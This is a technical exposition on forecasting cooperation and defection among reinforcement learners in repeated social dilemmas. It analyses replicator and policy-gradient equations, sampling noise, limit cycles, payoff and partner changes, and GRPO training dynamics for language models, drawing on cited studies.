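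In 100 self-play runs per setting, cooperation was more likely with smaller learning rates and less exploration. It never emerged when each agent took its less preferred action 20% of the time. Bertrand and colleagues say this is because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable with that much exploration. But for their payoffs and exploration rate, the stability test gives a threshold of γ = 0.38, well below the 0.6 they used. More likely, the strategy was still stable and the learners failed to reach or keep it.

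The learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* also began by preferring defection in every state. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, they moved to win-stay, lose-shift on average over 100 runs. Always defecting passes the stability test in this game, but sampling noise can move learners away from a stable strategy.

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a formula that predicts when independent Q-learners cooperate. The paper starts with a replicator equation for a simpler choice between two strategies for the whole game, grim trigger and always defecting. With b = 3 and c = 1, grim trigger earns a higher payoff only if the partner plays it with a probability above (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is 75% at γ = 0.4 and 6% at γ = 0.9. This probability is the boundary between the two strategies' basins of attraction.

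The width of a basin does not reflect how quickly the equation predicts change within it, so Schaefer added up that speed across each basin and took the ratio of the two totals. In simulations of 150,000 parameter combinations, with 100 games of a million rounds for each, cooperative strategies began to appear when this ratio approached a critical value. That value depends on the discount factor, the exploration rate and a correction that Schaefer fitted to the simulations for each learning rate. The formula for this value is therefore empirical, not derived, and it covers only learning and exploration rates between 0.01 and 0.1.

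Schaefer counted strategies as cooperative only if they recover from mutual defection, which excludes grim trigger. Schaefer found no similarly clear pattern when including unforgiving strategies. In many of the cooperative pairs, both learners always cooperated. That profile fails the stability test, so learners with fixed step sizes can end a long run at a profile the test rules out.

### Estimating basins from many starts

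When several profiles are stable, the forecaster needs to know how likely each one is. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) defines the basin of an equilibrium as the probability that learning ends there, given the distribution of starting points. The agents remember only whether both cooperated in the previous round, so each has four possible policies. They keep their policies fixed for a batch, estimate the value of each action, and then move the values they act on partway towards those estimates. Each agent skips some updates at random.

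In the simplest case, b = 3 and c = 1, exploration is rare, grim trigger is stable, and each update moves an agent all the way to its best reply. The best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger, and the best reply to each of the other three policies is to always defect. If two agents start with random policies, both start with grim trigger in 1 of 16 cases and stay there. In another 6 of 16 cases, only one starts with grim trigger, and both end up there if the other agent is the first to update alone, which happens half the time. Grim trigger's basin is therefore 1/16 + 3/16, or one quarter.

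Smaller updates can change this probability without changing which profiles are stable. Suppose one agent plays grim trigger and the other always defects. After mutual cooperation, the first would gain 1 by switching to defection, and the second would gain (3γ − 1)/(1 − γ) by switching to cooperation, which is 17 at γ = 0.9 and 0.33 at γ = 0.4. With small updates, the agent with more to gain usually switches first, so this pair tends to end in cooperation at γ = 0.9 and in defection at γ = 0.4. Martucci and colleagues likewise find that slower policy updates can favour either equilibrium, depending on these gains.

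Most games are too large for such calculations, so the forecaster has to simulate. Two agents with one round of memory have eight probabilities between them, and a grid with ten values for each would need 100 million runs. Choosing starting points at random takes far fewer runs, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of starts sampled and not on the number of probabilities. The forecaster runs the state-by-state equation from each start until it settles, matches the end point to one of the stable outcomes, and counts how many starts lead to each outcome. If 30% of 400 starts lead to cooperation, the standard error is about 2.3 percentage points. If none of 300 do, the basin for cooperation probably covers less than 1% of possible starts.

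The starting policies have to resemble those of the real agents. In the game with slow recovery at η = 0.5, two agents with equal policies reach cooperation only if they start out cooperating more than about 47% of the time. If starting probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, 53% of them would lead to cooperation, but none between 0.2 and 0.4 would.

For Q-learners, the forecaster also has to sample the initial Q-values. Some of the starts are worth repeating with the actual learning algorithm and several random seeds. If the same start leads to different outcomes, the equation's basin boundaries are too sharp, and the forecast for that start should be a probability.

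## Checking how long a forecast stays valid

A forecast that is right when training starts can be wrong a million rounds later. The small-step guarantee for Cross learners holds only for a bounded time. After that, random samples can move learners out of a state that is permanent under the equation, the equation's solution may never settle, or someone may change the payoffs or the partners. These causes have different effects, so a forecaster can usually tell them apart by rerunning a simulation with one setting changed.

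### Noise from finite samples

Learners update from a finite number of rounds, so their updates differ from the average that the equation uses. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* gives the size of this error for epsilon-greedy Q-learners that learn from batches of B rounds. Suppose a particular action in a particular state makes up a share π of rounds, and its learning target has variance v. The random part of one update to its estimate then has a standard deviation of about

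α√(v/(Bπ)).

Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. If the targets vary equally, the estimate for an action taken in 5% of rounds is more than four times as noisy as the estimate for one taken in 95%.

In a game with two stable states, this noise can move learners from one to the other. The same study simulated a Stag Hunt in which two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 2 while its partner earns 0. Both players used the same table of estimates, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1, and preferred defection at the start of all 100 runs. The deterministic equation predicted that they would defect forever. They soon moved to cooperation when batches were small but kept defecting when batches were large.

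To escape, the estimate for cooperating has to overtake the estimate for defecting. If the average gap between them is G, the expected wait grows roughly as

e^(BG²/(ασ²)),

where σ² measures how noisy the gap is. While both players defect, G is 0.85 and σ² is 15.25, so the exponent is about 0.47B, and five more rounds per batch multiply the wait by about ten. While both cooperate, G is 1.85 and σ² is only 1.75. The exponent is then about 19.6B, and the players practically never return to defection.

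The noise differs because the payoffs from exploring vary much more among defectors than among cooperators. A player that tries cooperating among defectors usually earns 0, but earns 4 if its partner happens to explore in the same round. In a small batch, one such coincidence can lift the estimate for cooperating above the estimate for defecting. A player that tries defecting among cooperators earns either 2 or 1.

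The formula assumes that nearly every batch contains both actions, which requires batches of about 100 rounds at ε = 0.1. With batches that large, the exponent is 47 and no feasible run would show an escape from defection. For batches small enough to produce escapes, the formula therefore predicts the trend but not a reliable waiting time.

Sampling noise can also change the outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma when agents remember past rounds. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied epsilon-greedy learners that remember one round. In the deterministic version, at most 40–50% of random starting values led to win-stay, lose-shift. When the agents learned from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, that share rose to over 80% of 1,000 runs. The shares for grim trigger and always-defect rose and then fell, which suggests that learners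 reached those strategies and later left them.

Batches of this size can keep learners on the deterministic path for a while but still be too small to hold them at its end point. Suppose two agents always defect except when they explore, with ε = 0.1. Both cooperate by accident in 0.25% of rounds, and after such a round each agent cooperates again 5% of the time. Each agent therefore tries cooperation after mutual cooperation only about once in 8,000 rounds, so most batches of 4,096 contain no example of it. Barfuss also expects more noise in rarely visited states.

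Noise can keep learners changing their strategies even when the equation leads to a single rest point. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011), two players chose among always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat for ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma at a time, and gradually forgot old payoffs. With the main simulation's settings, the equation spirals into a stable mixture of the three strategies. Players who updated after every 10 observations instead kept cycling between cooperation and defection, because random errors repeatedly pushed them away from the mixture as they spiralled back towards it.

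The size of these cycles was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations per update. Galla's formula for their frequencies was still reasonably accurate at 10 observations per update but failed at 1. The average of 100 runs followed the equation closely because the cycles in different runs were out of step and cancelled out. A forecaster who plots only the average could therefore miss the cycles.

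Sampling noise usually makes runs with identical settings and starting points diverge from the equation's forecast at different times. The forecaster can test for it by quadrupling the batch size. This halves the size of cycles sustained by noise and makes escapes far rarer, but doesn't change the size of cycles that the equation itself produces.

### Dynamics that never settle

The plain replicator equation cannot produce cycles or chaos in the memoryless Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting always yields a higher payoff, so each agent's log odds of cooperating only fall, and the agents can never return to an earlier pair of policies. Having only two actions would not guarantee this, since paths in Matching Pennies circle.

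That protection disappears when agents choose among strategies for a whole repeated game. In Galla's game, a player loses 0.08 per round by using tit-for-tat, so always cooperating does slightly better against a tit-for-tat player. Always defecting does best against a partner that always cooperates. Against a partner that mixes tit-for-tat with always defecting, tit-for-tat earns more than always defecting if the partner plays tit-for-tat more than about 10% of the time. If the players forget little, the equation's paths still end near constant defection. With somewhat more forgetting, the equation also has a cycle that attracts nearby paths.

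Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, show how to look for cycles without simulation. The forecaster draws a point for every combination of actions and an arrow from one point to another wherever a single agent would gain by making that change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every arrow leads towards mutual defection. If the arrows form a loop of more than four combinations and no arrow leads out, the loop attracts nearby paths under the replicator equation, whatever the size of the gains. For loops with arrows leading out, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a separate stability test that a computer can run efficiently.

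Three agents with two actions each can produce such a loop. In a game devised by the economist James Jordan, the first agent is rewarded for matching the second, the second for matching the third, and the third for differing from the first. If all three begin with the same action, the third switches, then the second, then the first. Three more switches return them to their starting actions. Under the replicator equation, the agents stay near each combination of actions longer each time they go around the loop, so a run can look settled for most of its length.

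Exploration can stop this cycle, but the agents then settle on random play. Suppose each agent in Jordan's game earns 1 when it gets what it wants and 0 otherwise, and the Boltzmann equation's exploration term is added with temperature T. A short calculation shows that the rest point where all three choose at random is stable if T is above 0.25. Below that, small deviations grow.

*Stabilization Limits of Payoff-Based Higher-Order Replicator Dynamics* (Abdelraouf, Gupta and Shamma, 2026) proves more generally that a replicator equation with forgetting can have a stable rest point in any game whose payoffs vary smoothly with the policies, although that point is generally not a Nash equilibrium. The paper also shows that the way a learner processes payoffs internally can cause instability. In one three-action game, the plain equation returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, but adding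 a smoothed copy of recent payoffs to the learner's running totals makes the equilibrium unstable. The same addition cannot destabilise the corresponding type of two-action game, because with only two actions the policy can move only back and forth along a line.

In larger systems, the amount of exploration needed for learning to settle depends on who interacts with whom. Hussain and Belardinelli drew random payoff tables for competitive games on a network. Learning settled with little exploration when neighbours' payoffs were exactly opposed, and needed more the less closely opposed they were. Earlier studies in which every agent interacted with every other had found that the required exploration rises with the number of agents. On a network, it depends instead on how many neighbours each agent has, and adding agents without adding neighbours did not make instability more likely.

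If agents add up the rewards from all their neighbours, rescaling time in Hussain and Belardinelli's averaged equation shows that the required temperature grows with the square root of the number of neighbours. Going from 4 neighbours to 16 would double the required temperature. The theory is exact only for a very large number of actions and overestimates the exploration needed in games with fewer actions. It covers competitive games, not social dilemmas, so its numbers cannot be carried over directly.

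Some systems keep changing because the agents change their own environment. *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games* (2020) reports that cooperation and the environment can oscillate together persistently. Someone who tracked only the policies would see payoffs rise and fall and might look for an outside cause. Adding the state of the environment to the equation avoids this mistake.

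If the equation is chaotic, tiny errors in the starting policies grow until the forecast path is useless. Suppose an error doubles every 1,000 rounds. An initial error of 0.001 then reaches 0.1 after about 6,600 rounds, and measuring the starting policies ten times more precisely extends this by only about 3,300 rounds. The forecaster can test for this by running the equation twice from starting points that differ by 0.001. If the two paths separate completely, the forecaster can still predict the range of behaviour and perhaps its average, but not what the agents will be doing at a given round.

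### Changes in payoffs

After an outside change, the forecaster has to restart the equation from the agents' current policies. How quickly the agents respond depends on how far their policies have already moved. Suppose two agents play a donation game with c = 1 and start by cooperating half the time. Under the plain replicator equation, their log odds of cooperating start at 0 and fall by 1 per unit of time. After 10 units they are at −10, so each agent cooperates about once in 22,000 rounds.

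A designer now adds a subsidy of 3 to each agent's payoff whenever it cooperates. Cooperating then yields 2 more than defecting, so the log odds rise by 2 per unit and take 5 units to return to 0.

The result is very different if past preferences fade at a rate of 0.5, as they do in the forgetting equation that Galla used. With L for the log odds, the equation before the subsidy is

dL/dt = −1 − 0.5L,

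and afterwards it is dL/dt = 2 − 0.5L. Before the subsidy, L never falls below −2. After 10 units the agents still cooperate 12% of the time, and the subsidy restores even odds in about 0.8 units.

| Time before the subsidy | Recovery without forgetting | Recovery with forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.81 |

Without forgetting, a long period of defection makes the agents slower to respond to any later incentive, but the delay soon reaches a maximum if they do forget.

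The figure of 5 units is too optimistic for most runs if agents learn only from the actions they take. If a unit is 100 rounds, an agent that cooperates once in 22,000 rounds has only about a 2% chance of cooperating at all in the next 500, so it will probably not discover the subsidy by the time the equation predicts even odds. A designer could avoid this by introducing the subsidy earlier or by temporarily making agents explore more.

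Some payoff changes leave a forecast valid for some learners but not for others. Rescaling every payoff by the same factor changes only the speed of the plain replicator equation, but it moves a Boltzmann Q-learner's rest point. It may have no effect on learners that rescale their returns during training.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* tested this in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two coin-collecting games with two and four agents, and a harvesting game with twelve. Each method had 20 runs of 4,000 training epochs. The rewards followed one of four schedules:

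- steady growth to five times their original size
- decay to about 2% of it
- growth in steps, starting at ten times the original size
- swings that repeatedly brought them close to zero.

Ordinary independent learners were unaffected, because the algorithm rescaled their returns in every epoch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Most methods that let agents reward or penalise one another did worse. In one of them, MATE, cooperating agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, set to 1 in these experiments. Cooperation under MATE lasted only in the harvesting game with steady growth, and in some other cases it fell below that of the ordinary learners.

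The payoff table explains part of this. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, mutual defection gives each −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −3. If every reward grows by a factor k while the token stays at 1, cooperating yields 3 − k more than defecting against a cooperator and 1 − k more against a defector. Between k = 1 and k = 3, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable. Above 3, defecting always yields more. Steady growth passes that threshold halfway through training, and the stepwise schedule starts well above it, so a forecaster could have predicted trouble for cooperation in both cases. But MATE's cooperation also deteriorated when rewards decayed, where the table predicts that it would last because the token becomes relatively more valuable.

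The study's own method, DRIVE, has agents exchange the differences between their rewards. When one agent defects alone, the exchange in effect swaps the two agents' payoffs, so the incentive to cooperate scales with the rewards. Cooperation under DRIVE persisted on the first three schedules. On the fourth, it dipped when the rewards fell close to zero, then recovered. The method relies on agents reporting their rewards truthfully.

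A forecaster can test for payoff drift by comparing the payoff table at the start of training with one measured later for the same behaviours. If any payoff difference between cooperating and defecting has changed sign, the old end state may no longer be stable. If only the sizes of the differences have changed, the forecaster needs to check how the learner scales its rewards before keeping the old time scale or rest point.

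### Changes in partners

A forecast can also expire because agents start choosing their partners. The equations so far assume that an agent's current action does not affect who it plays next. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) dropped this assumption in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*. They simulated 1,000 agents trained by policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. In each round, an agent gained c = 0.1 by defecting and b = 3 if its partner cooperated. Each training episode had two rounds, and a fixed rule decided whether an agent kept its partner for the second.

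Defection took over if agents always kept their partners or always switched. Two other rules produced a cluster of cooperators alongside a cluster of defectors. One, called "out-for-tat", kept a pair together only if both had cooperated, and the other kept a pair together only if both had defected.

Out-for-tat works because an agent that cooperates gets to keep a partner that has just cooperated, and such a partner is more cooperative than average. An agent that defects always draws a new one. The difference in the second partner's expected probability of cooperating equals the variance of that probability across the population. Cooperating in both rounds costs 2c, so cooperation grows on average if

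b × variance > 2c.

The reverse rule gives the same condition, since an agent that defects is then more likely to be stuck with a defector. If all agents have the same policy, the variance is zero and neither rule helps. The variance can't exceed one quarter, so cooperation in two-round episodes requires b to be more than eight times c. Russell and colleagues put the limit at four times c, but that figure does not follow from their condition. Longer episodes can support cooperation at lower values of b.

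With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the variance has to exceed 0.067 for cooperation to rise. In the main experiment it started at 0.05, so the average equation predicts cooperation will fall at first. Two clusters formed anyway, which means the agents' policies spread out during training. Russell and colleagues attribute some of this spread to random updates. When every agent began with a cooperation probability of 0.5, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a cooperative cluster.

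They therefore added noise to the equation and compared it with 30 simulations of five million episodes each. At a learning rate of 0.01, the noisy equation closely matched the distribution of policies under all four rules. It matched less well at higher learning rates, which helped cooperation form. The equation would therefore be least reliable for forecasting in the conditions where partner selection helps most.

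For memoryless agents, the forecaster can check whether partner selection matters by comparing the cooperation rates of the partners an agent meets after cooperating and those it meets after defecting. If the rates differ, an equation based on random matching no longer applies, even if the payoff table has stayed the same.

### Finding where simulation and equation part

The forecaster first needs a rule for deciding when a simulation has diverged too far from the forecast. Some mismatch is unavoidable because, as Barfuss notes, matching the deterministic equation exactly would take infinite computation. One reasonable rule is that a run has diverged once its probability of cooperating has differed from the predicted one by more than 0.1 for 1,000 rounds in a row. The rule should apply to each run separately, because the average across runs can follow the equation even when no single run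 does.

1. Run the actual learning algorithm about 100 times from the starting policies used in the equation. Record the round at which each run parts from it.
2. Quadruple the batch size and repeat. If noise is the cause, typical deviations halve and escapes from stable states become much rarer.
3. Return to the original batch size and cut the step size to a quarter. Learning is now four times slower, so compare the runs after four times as many rounds. Noise should again fall by about half, whereas oscillations from lagging estimates remain.
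4. Shift the starting policies by 0.001 in the equation and see whether the paths separate. Then try larger shifts in both the equation and the simulation to find out whether they lead to a different end state.
5. Change the payoffs halfway through a run, by an amount that could plausibly occur in use. Restart the equation from the policies at that moment and compare the predicted recovery with the actual one.

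For Q-learners, the second and third steps are best done together, because larger batches reduce noise but can also remove a cooperative state by evening out update frequencies. If larger batches change the outcome and smaller update steps do not, noise is probably not the cause.

The recorded times limit what the forecaster can promise. If none of 100 runs leaves mutual defection within a million rounds, the escape rate is probably below 3 per 100 million rounds, provided it stays constant. At that upper limit, a run of ten million rounds would still have about a one-in-four chance of an escape.

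## Adapting the equation to policy-gradient training

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually use policy gradient. Its equation has the same rest points as the replicator equation, but under policy gradient the cooperation rate changes much more slowly near full cooperation or full defection. A model that starts out cooperating 99% of the time can therefore look stable for most of the time before its cooperation collapses.

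### The two-action equation

A softmax policy stores a number for each action, called a logit, and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. With logits z_C and z_D, the log odds of cooperating are z_C − z_D. The agent's average reward is xE_C + (1 − x)E_D, and policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on that average:

dz_C/dt = x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D)

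dz_D/dt = −x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D).

The log odds therefore change at the rate 2x(1 − x)(E_C − E_D). The probability x changes x(1 − x) times as fast as the log odds, which gives

dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)²(E_C − E_D).

Russell and colleagues derive the same equation for REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that learns from sampled rewards. With step size α, one unit of time in the equation is 1/α rounds.

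*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the gradient for any number of actions. Each entry is the action's probability times its payoff advantage over the average. This expression is also the right-hand side of the replicator equation, so the two are easy to confuse, but here it gives the rate of change of the action's logit rather than its probability. Converting logits to probabilities introduces an extra factor.

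With two actions, the natural gradient removes the factor 2x(1 − x), so the log odds change at the rate E_C − E_D and x follows the replicator equation exactly. The natural gradient measures a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, whereas the plain gradient measures it by the change in the logits. Adding 1 to the log odds moves x from 0.5 to 0.73, but from 0.99 only to 0.996. The updates of Geng and colleagues' actor-critic learners already lack this factor, because they add estimated returns directly to the log odds.

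### How a strong start hides a collapse

In the donation game, E_C − E_D is −c. Under the replicator equation, cooperation takes ln(x/(1 − x))/c units of time to fall from x to one half. Under plain policy gradient it takes

[ln(x/(1 − x)) + (2x − 1)/(2x(1 − x))]/c.

| Starting cooperation | Replicator equation | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2/c | 6.6/c |
| 99% | 4.6/c | 54/c |
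| 99.9% | 6.9/c | 506/c |

If initial defections are ten times rarer, the time increases by 2.3/c under the replicator equation but is multiplied by almost ten under plain policy gradient. With c = 1 and α = 0.01, a fall in cooperation from 99% takes about 460 rounds under the replicator equation and about 5,400 under policy gradient. Halfway through those 5,400 rounds, the agent still cooperates about 98% of the time.

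The defection rate gives an earlier warning. While cooperation is high, one divided by that rate falls by about 2c per unit of time. If c is 1 and a model's defection rate rises from 1 in 100 choices to 1 in 90 over five units of time, the collapse is roughly 45 units away. Detecting such a small change by counting moves would take tens of thousands of games. But if a single token decides the move, the developer can read that token's probability from the model's output.

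Policy-gradient learners are just as slow to recover when the best action changes. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) tested one in Matching Pennies against an opponent that played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. They measured regret, which is how much less total reward the learner earned than the best fixed action would have. Regret grew with the length of the game, even with a step size tuned for each length, and it grew in direct proportion to the length when they added a third action that always lost. An exponential-weights learner, whose continuous-time limit is the replicator equation, had nearly constant regret.

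Hennes and colleagues therefore propose a one-line change that adds each action's advantage to its logit. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this makes learning from samples noisier. An agent that defects 1% of the time has to weight each sampled defection by 100 to get the average right. Plain policy gradient also multiplies by the action's probability, which cancels that weight.

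The difference in speed can also change the end state in games with several stable states. Suppose one agent in the Stag Hunt begins by hunting stag 95% of the time and the other 20%. The first starts to hunt stag less often and the second more often, and the end state depends on whose rate crosses two thirds first. Under the replicator equation, the first agent's rate does, and both end up hunting hare. Under plain policy gradient, the first agent's rate hardly moves from 95%, so the second agent's crosses first and both end up hunting stag. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both equations lead to mutual defection.

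### The limiting equation for GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the policy-gradient method used to train the language models DeepSeek-Math and DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses. The algorithm scores each response by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and usually dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then updates the model to make responses with positive scores more likely.

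If each response's reward is independent of the other responses, subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise without changing the average direction of learning. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, as groups grow, GRPO becomes equivalent to a policy gradient with access to the policy's true expected reward at every step.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive GRPO's limiting equation for a model that answers a prompt either well or badly. The probability of a bad answer, p, changes at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)² times the difference between the average scores of good and bad answers. Without reward noise, they describe GRPO as pure selection with a replicator-type drift. "Replicator-type" matters here, because the squared factor belongs to plain policy gradient. (Their equation has no factor of 2 because it uses one logit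 instead of two.)

The predicted direction was tested by training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code with corrupted pass-or-fail rewards. Accuracy rose as long as good programs were marked as passing more often than bad ones, and fell when the corruption reversed this. These results support the predicted direction but not the predicted time scale.

To apply the equation to a game, the forecaster replaces "good" and "bad" with the two actions, cooperate and defect. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes the time scale. If the partner always makes the same move, rewards in a group differ only by c, the gain from defecting, so c cancels out. In large groups, a fall from 99% to 50% cooperation then takes about 10 units of time, however small c is. If the partner's moves vary, the variation raises the standard deviation and slows learning. For two agents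 with equal policies, b = 3 and c = 1, the same fall takes about 31 units.

Small groups make the path less regular. At 99% cooperation, 92% of groups of eight contain no defection, so they can't be used to compare the two actions. The push towards defection therefore comes in occasional jumps. Rad and colleagues compare this sampling noise to genetic drift and find that it shrinks with the square root of the group size.

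A language model can also cooperate or defect in many wordings. If each wording had its own logit, the factor 2 in the two-action equation would be replaced by the probability that two random cooperative responses use the same wording, plus the same probability for defections. With ten equally common wordings of each, the sum is 0.2 and learning is ten times slower. Real networks do not learn each wording separately, so the true speed is probably between the two-action speed and this slower one.

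Plain policy gradient also favours whichever of two equally good behaviours is already more common. Against cooperators, always cooperating and tit-for-tat earn the same. The ratio between them stays constant under the replicator equation, but under plain policy gradient it shifts towards the more common one as long as both earn more than the average. A model that mostly cooperates unconditionally at the start can therefore become less likely to retaliate, which makes later defection more profitable.

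A penalty for drifting from an earlier policy can also change the forecast. The drift is usually measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Rad and colleagues recover the plain replicator equation when each update penalises divergence from the current policy. GRPO's optional penalty instead measures divergence from a fixed reference model, which moves the rest point. If the penalty has weight β and the algorithm does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, the log odds of cooperating in the donation game settle c/β below those of the reference model. For example, if the reference model cooperates 99% of the time and c = 1, the trained model ends up cooperating 93% of the time at β = 0.5 but less than 1% at β = 0.1. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) reports that many implementations drop the penalty, in which case the equation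 predicts that cooperation will collapse.

### When groupmates affect each other's rewards

Subtracting the group mean is harmless only if one response cannot affect another's reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove what happens otherwise. For a group of K responses, the average update favours responses according to

own reward + w × total reward of the groupmates, with w = −1/(K − 1).

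The weight on groupmates' rewards is negative because a response that helps its groupmates raises the mean that the algorithm compares it with. GRPO therefore favours responses that score higher than the others in their group. Maximising the group's total reward would require a weight of +1. A baseline that does not depend on the group gives a weight of 0.

Suppose the two groupmates are the two players in a donation game, where a player who cooperates loses c and gives its groupmate b. With K = 2 the weight is −1, so the benefit to the groupmate counts as a further loss, and the push towards defection rises from c to b + c. If both players make the same move, they earn the same reward and neither move is reinforced, but if only one defects, it earns b + c more than its groupmate.

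When each player's benefit is averaged over all its groupmates, the push toward defection in groups of K is c + b/(K − 1). With b = 3 and c = 1, it is 4 in groups of two, 2 in groups of four and about 1.4 in groups of eight. A fine on defection has to exceed these values for GRPO to train the model to cooperate. According to the payoff table, any fine above 1 makes cooperation the better choice, but in groups of two, GRPO would still train the model to defect with a fine of 3.

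The theorem covers any reward that treats groupmates alike, but Gao and colleagues tested it on rewards for diversity, not on social dilemmas. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for differing from groupmates. In groups of two, the theory predicts that the bonus has no effect under GRPO, and the trained model always chose the best option, even with a bonus weight of 5. In groups of four with a weight of 1, the trained model chose the two best options with probabilities 0.878 and 0.122, against predictions of 0.875 and 0.125. In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, including runs with other baselines, the differences between predicted and trained probabilities added up to at most 0.018 over the four options.

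In a second test, the model answered opinion surveys as a randomly chosen adult from a given country and was rewarded for matching the country's real distribution of answers. GRPO with two responses per question collapsed onto the majority answer and ended up further from the real distribution than the untrained model. Across 13 combinations of method and group size, the correlation between the predicted and measured probabilities of the most common answer was 0.995, although the measured values were 0.05 lower on average. Both experiments are strong evidence that the theory predicts where training ends, but they don't test the collapse times above.

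A forecaster therefore needs to know which rewards go into the mean. If a group contains both players of the same game, the theorem applies. If it contains the same player's side of several independent games, the push stays at c. Gao and colleagues note that a multi-agent version of GRPO avoids the problem by taking baselines from separate episodes. Researchers have also trained language models with GRPO in social dilemmas, which tests the forecast more directly.

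### What neural networks add

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of responses. To prevent large jumps, it uses clipping, which removes the incentive to keep changing a response's probability once that probability has moved by a set share, commonly about 20%. Rad and colleagues calculate that clipping does not affect the average drift when steps are small, and Gao and colleagues prove that it leaves the rest points unchanged. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, clipping affected more than half of the samples early in training, yet the policies still converged to the predicted points. The largest total difference from those points was 0.074 with eight passes over each batch.

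Clipping can slow the rise of defection when steps are large. If the probability of defecting can grow by only about 20% per batch, going from 1% to 50% takes at least 22 batches, even if the equation predicts fewer. This limit is rough because updates from other samples can push a probability past the clipping point.

Generalisation between situations is harder to account for. The state-by-state equations let the agent learn separately in each situation, but a network uses the same parameters in all of them. For plain policy gradient, the log odds of cooperating in situation s then change at the rate

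dL_s/dt = Σ k(s, s′) d(s′) x_s′(1 − x_s′) A_s′.

The sum runs over all situations s′, where d(s′) is how often a situation occurs and A_s′ is how much more cooperating earns than defecting in it. The term k(s, s′) measures how strongly training in s′ carries over to s, and is the dot product of the gradients of the log odds of cooperating in the two situations. If the policy is a table with a separate logit for each action in each situation, k is 2 when s and s′ are the same and 0 otherwise, and the equation reduces to the two-action equation.

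Suppose an agent meets two kinds of partner equally often. Defecting earns 1 more against the first kind, and cooperating earns 0.5 more against the second, which retaliates. If the network can't tell the partners apart, defecting earns 0.25 more on average, and the agent learns to defect against both. A separate equation for each kind of partner would predict lasting cooperation with the second.

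Training can move behaviour in opposite directions in two nearly identical situations. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) first taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but it fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B, because the model now always answered as Alice.

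This failure shows that reinforcement can select whole patterns of behaviour, but not how often such failures occur in ordinary training, because Barzdukas and colleagues built it deliberately. In a social dilemma, training against one kind of partner could select a pattern that includes defecting against another. A forecaster can check for this by measuring the log odds of cooperation in situations that training leaves out.

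### Agents that share one network

Developers often train many agents with a single network to save computation. If two such agents see the same inputs, their policies are always equal, and the one-population equation applies instead of the two-agent one. With the earlier fine of 1.5, for example, they each settle at cooperating half the time, and neither can end up exploiting the other unless their inputs differ.

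Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a larger case, in which 900 agents on a grid each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their four neighbours. All the agents shared one Q-network, a neural network that estimates action values from an input instead of storing them in a table. The input was the last move of the agent and each neighbour. They used value learning rather than policy gradient, but sharing a network raises the same problem.

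Each agent received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A lone defector received 1 + D and its neighbour −D, so defecting raised an agent's payoff by D whatever its neighbour did. The agents used Boltzmann exploration with a temperature that fell during training. Weng and Lee then turned off learning, set the temperature to 0.1 and measured cooperation.

For D = 0.25, the memoryless Boltzmann equation predicts about 8% cooperation at that temperature, regardless of how much the agents explored in training. In the simulations, cooperation was high after training with little exploration and fell steadily as exploration increased. The agents could respond to past moves and gave future rewards a weight of 0.99, so some of the cooperation may have been worthwhile for them. The experiments do not show how much of the cooperation was worthwhile and how much came from errors in the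 estimated values.

As exploration increased, the network's estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together, and its internal features no longer separated the two actions clearly. The values stayed finite and training converged, so Weng and Lee rule out numerical instability. But when the gap between the values is near zero, agents choose almost at random rather than firmly preferring defection. At a temperature of 0.1, agents still cooperate 27% of the time when the gap favours defecting by 0.1. Weng and Lee also report a check in which agents supposedly always take the action with the higher value, but they give its temperature as 1, at which small gaps again lead to nearly random choices.

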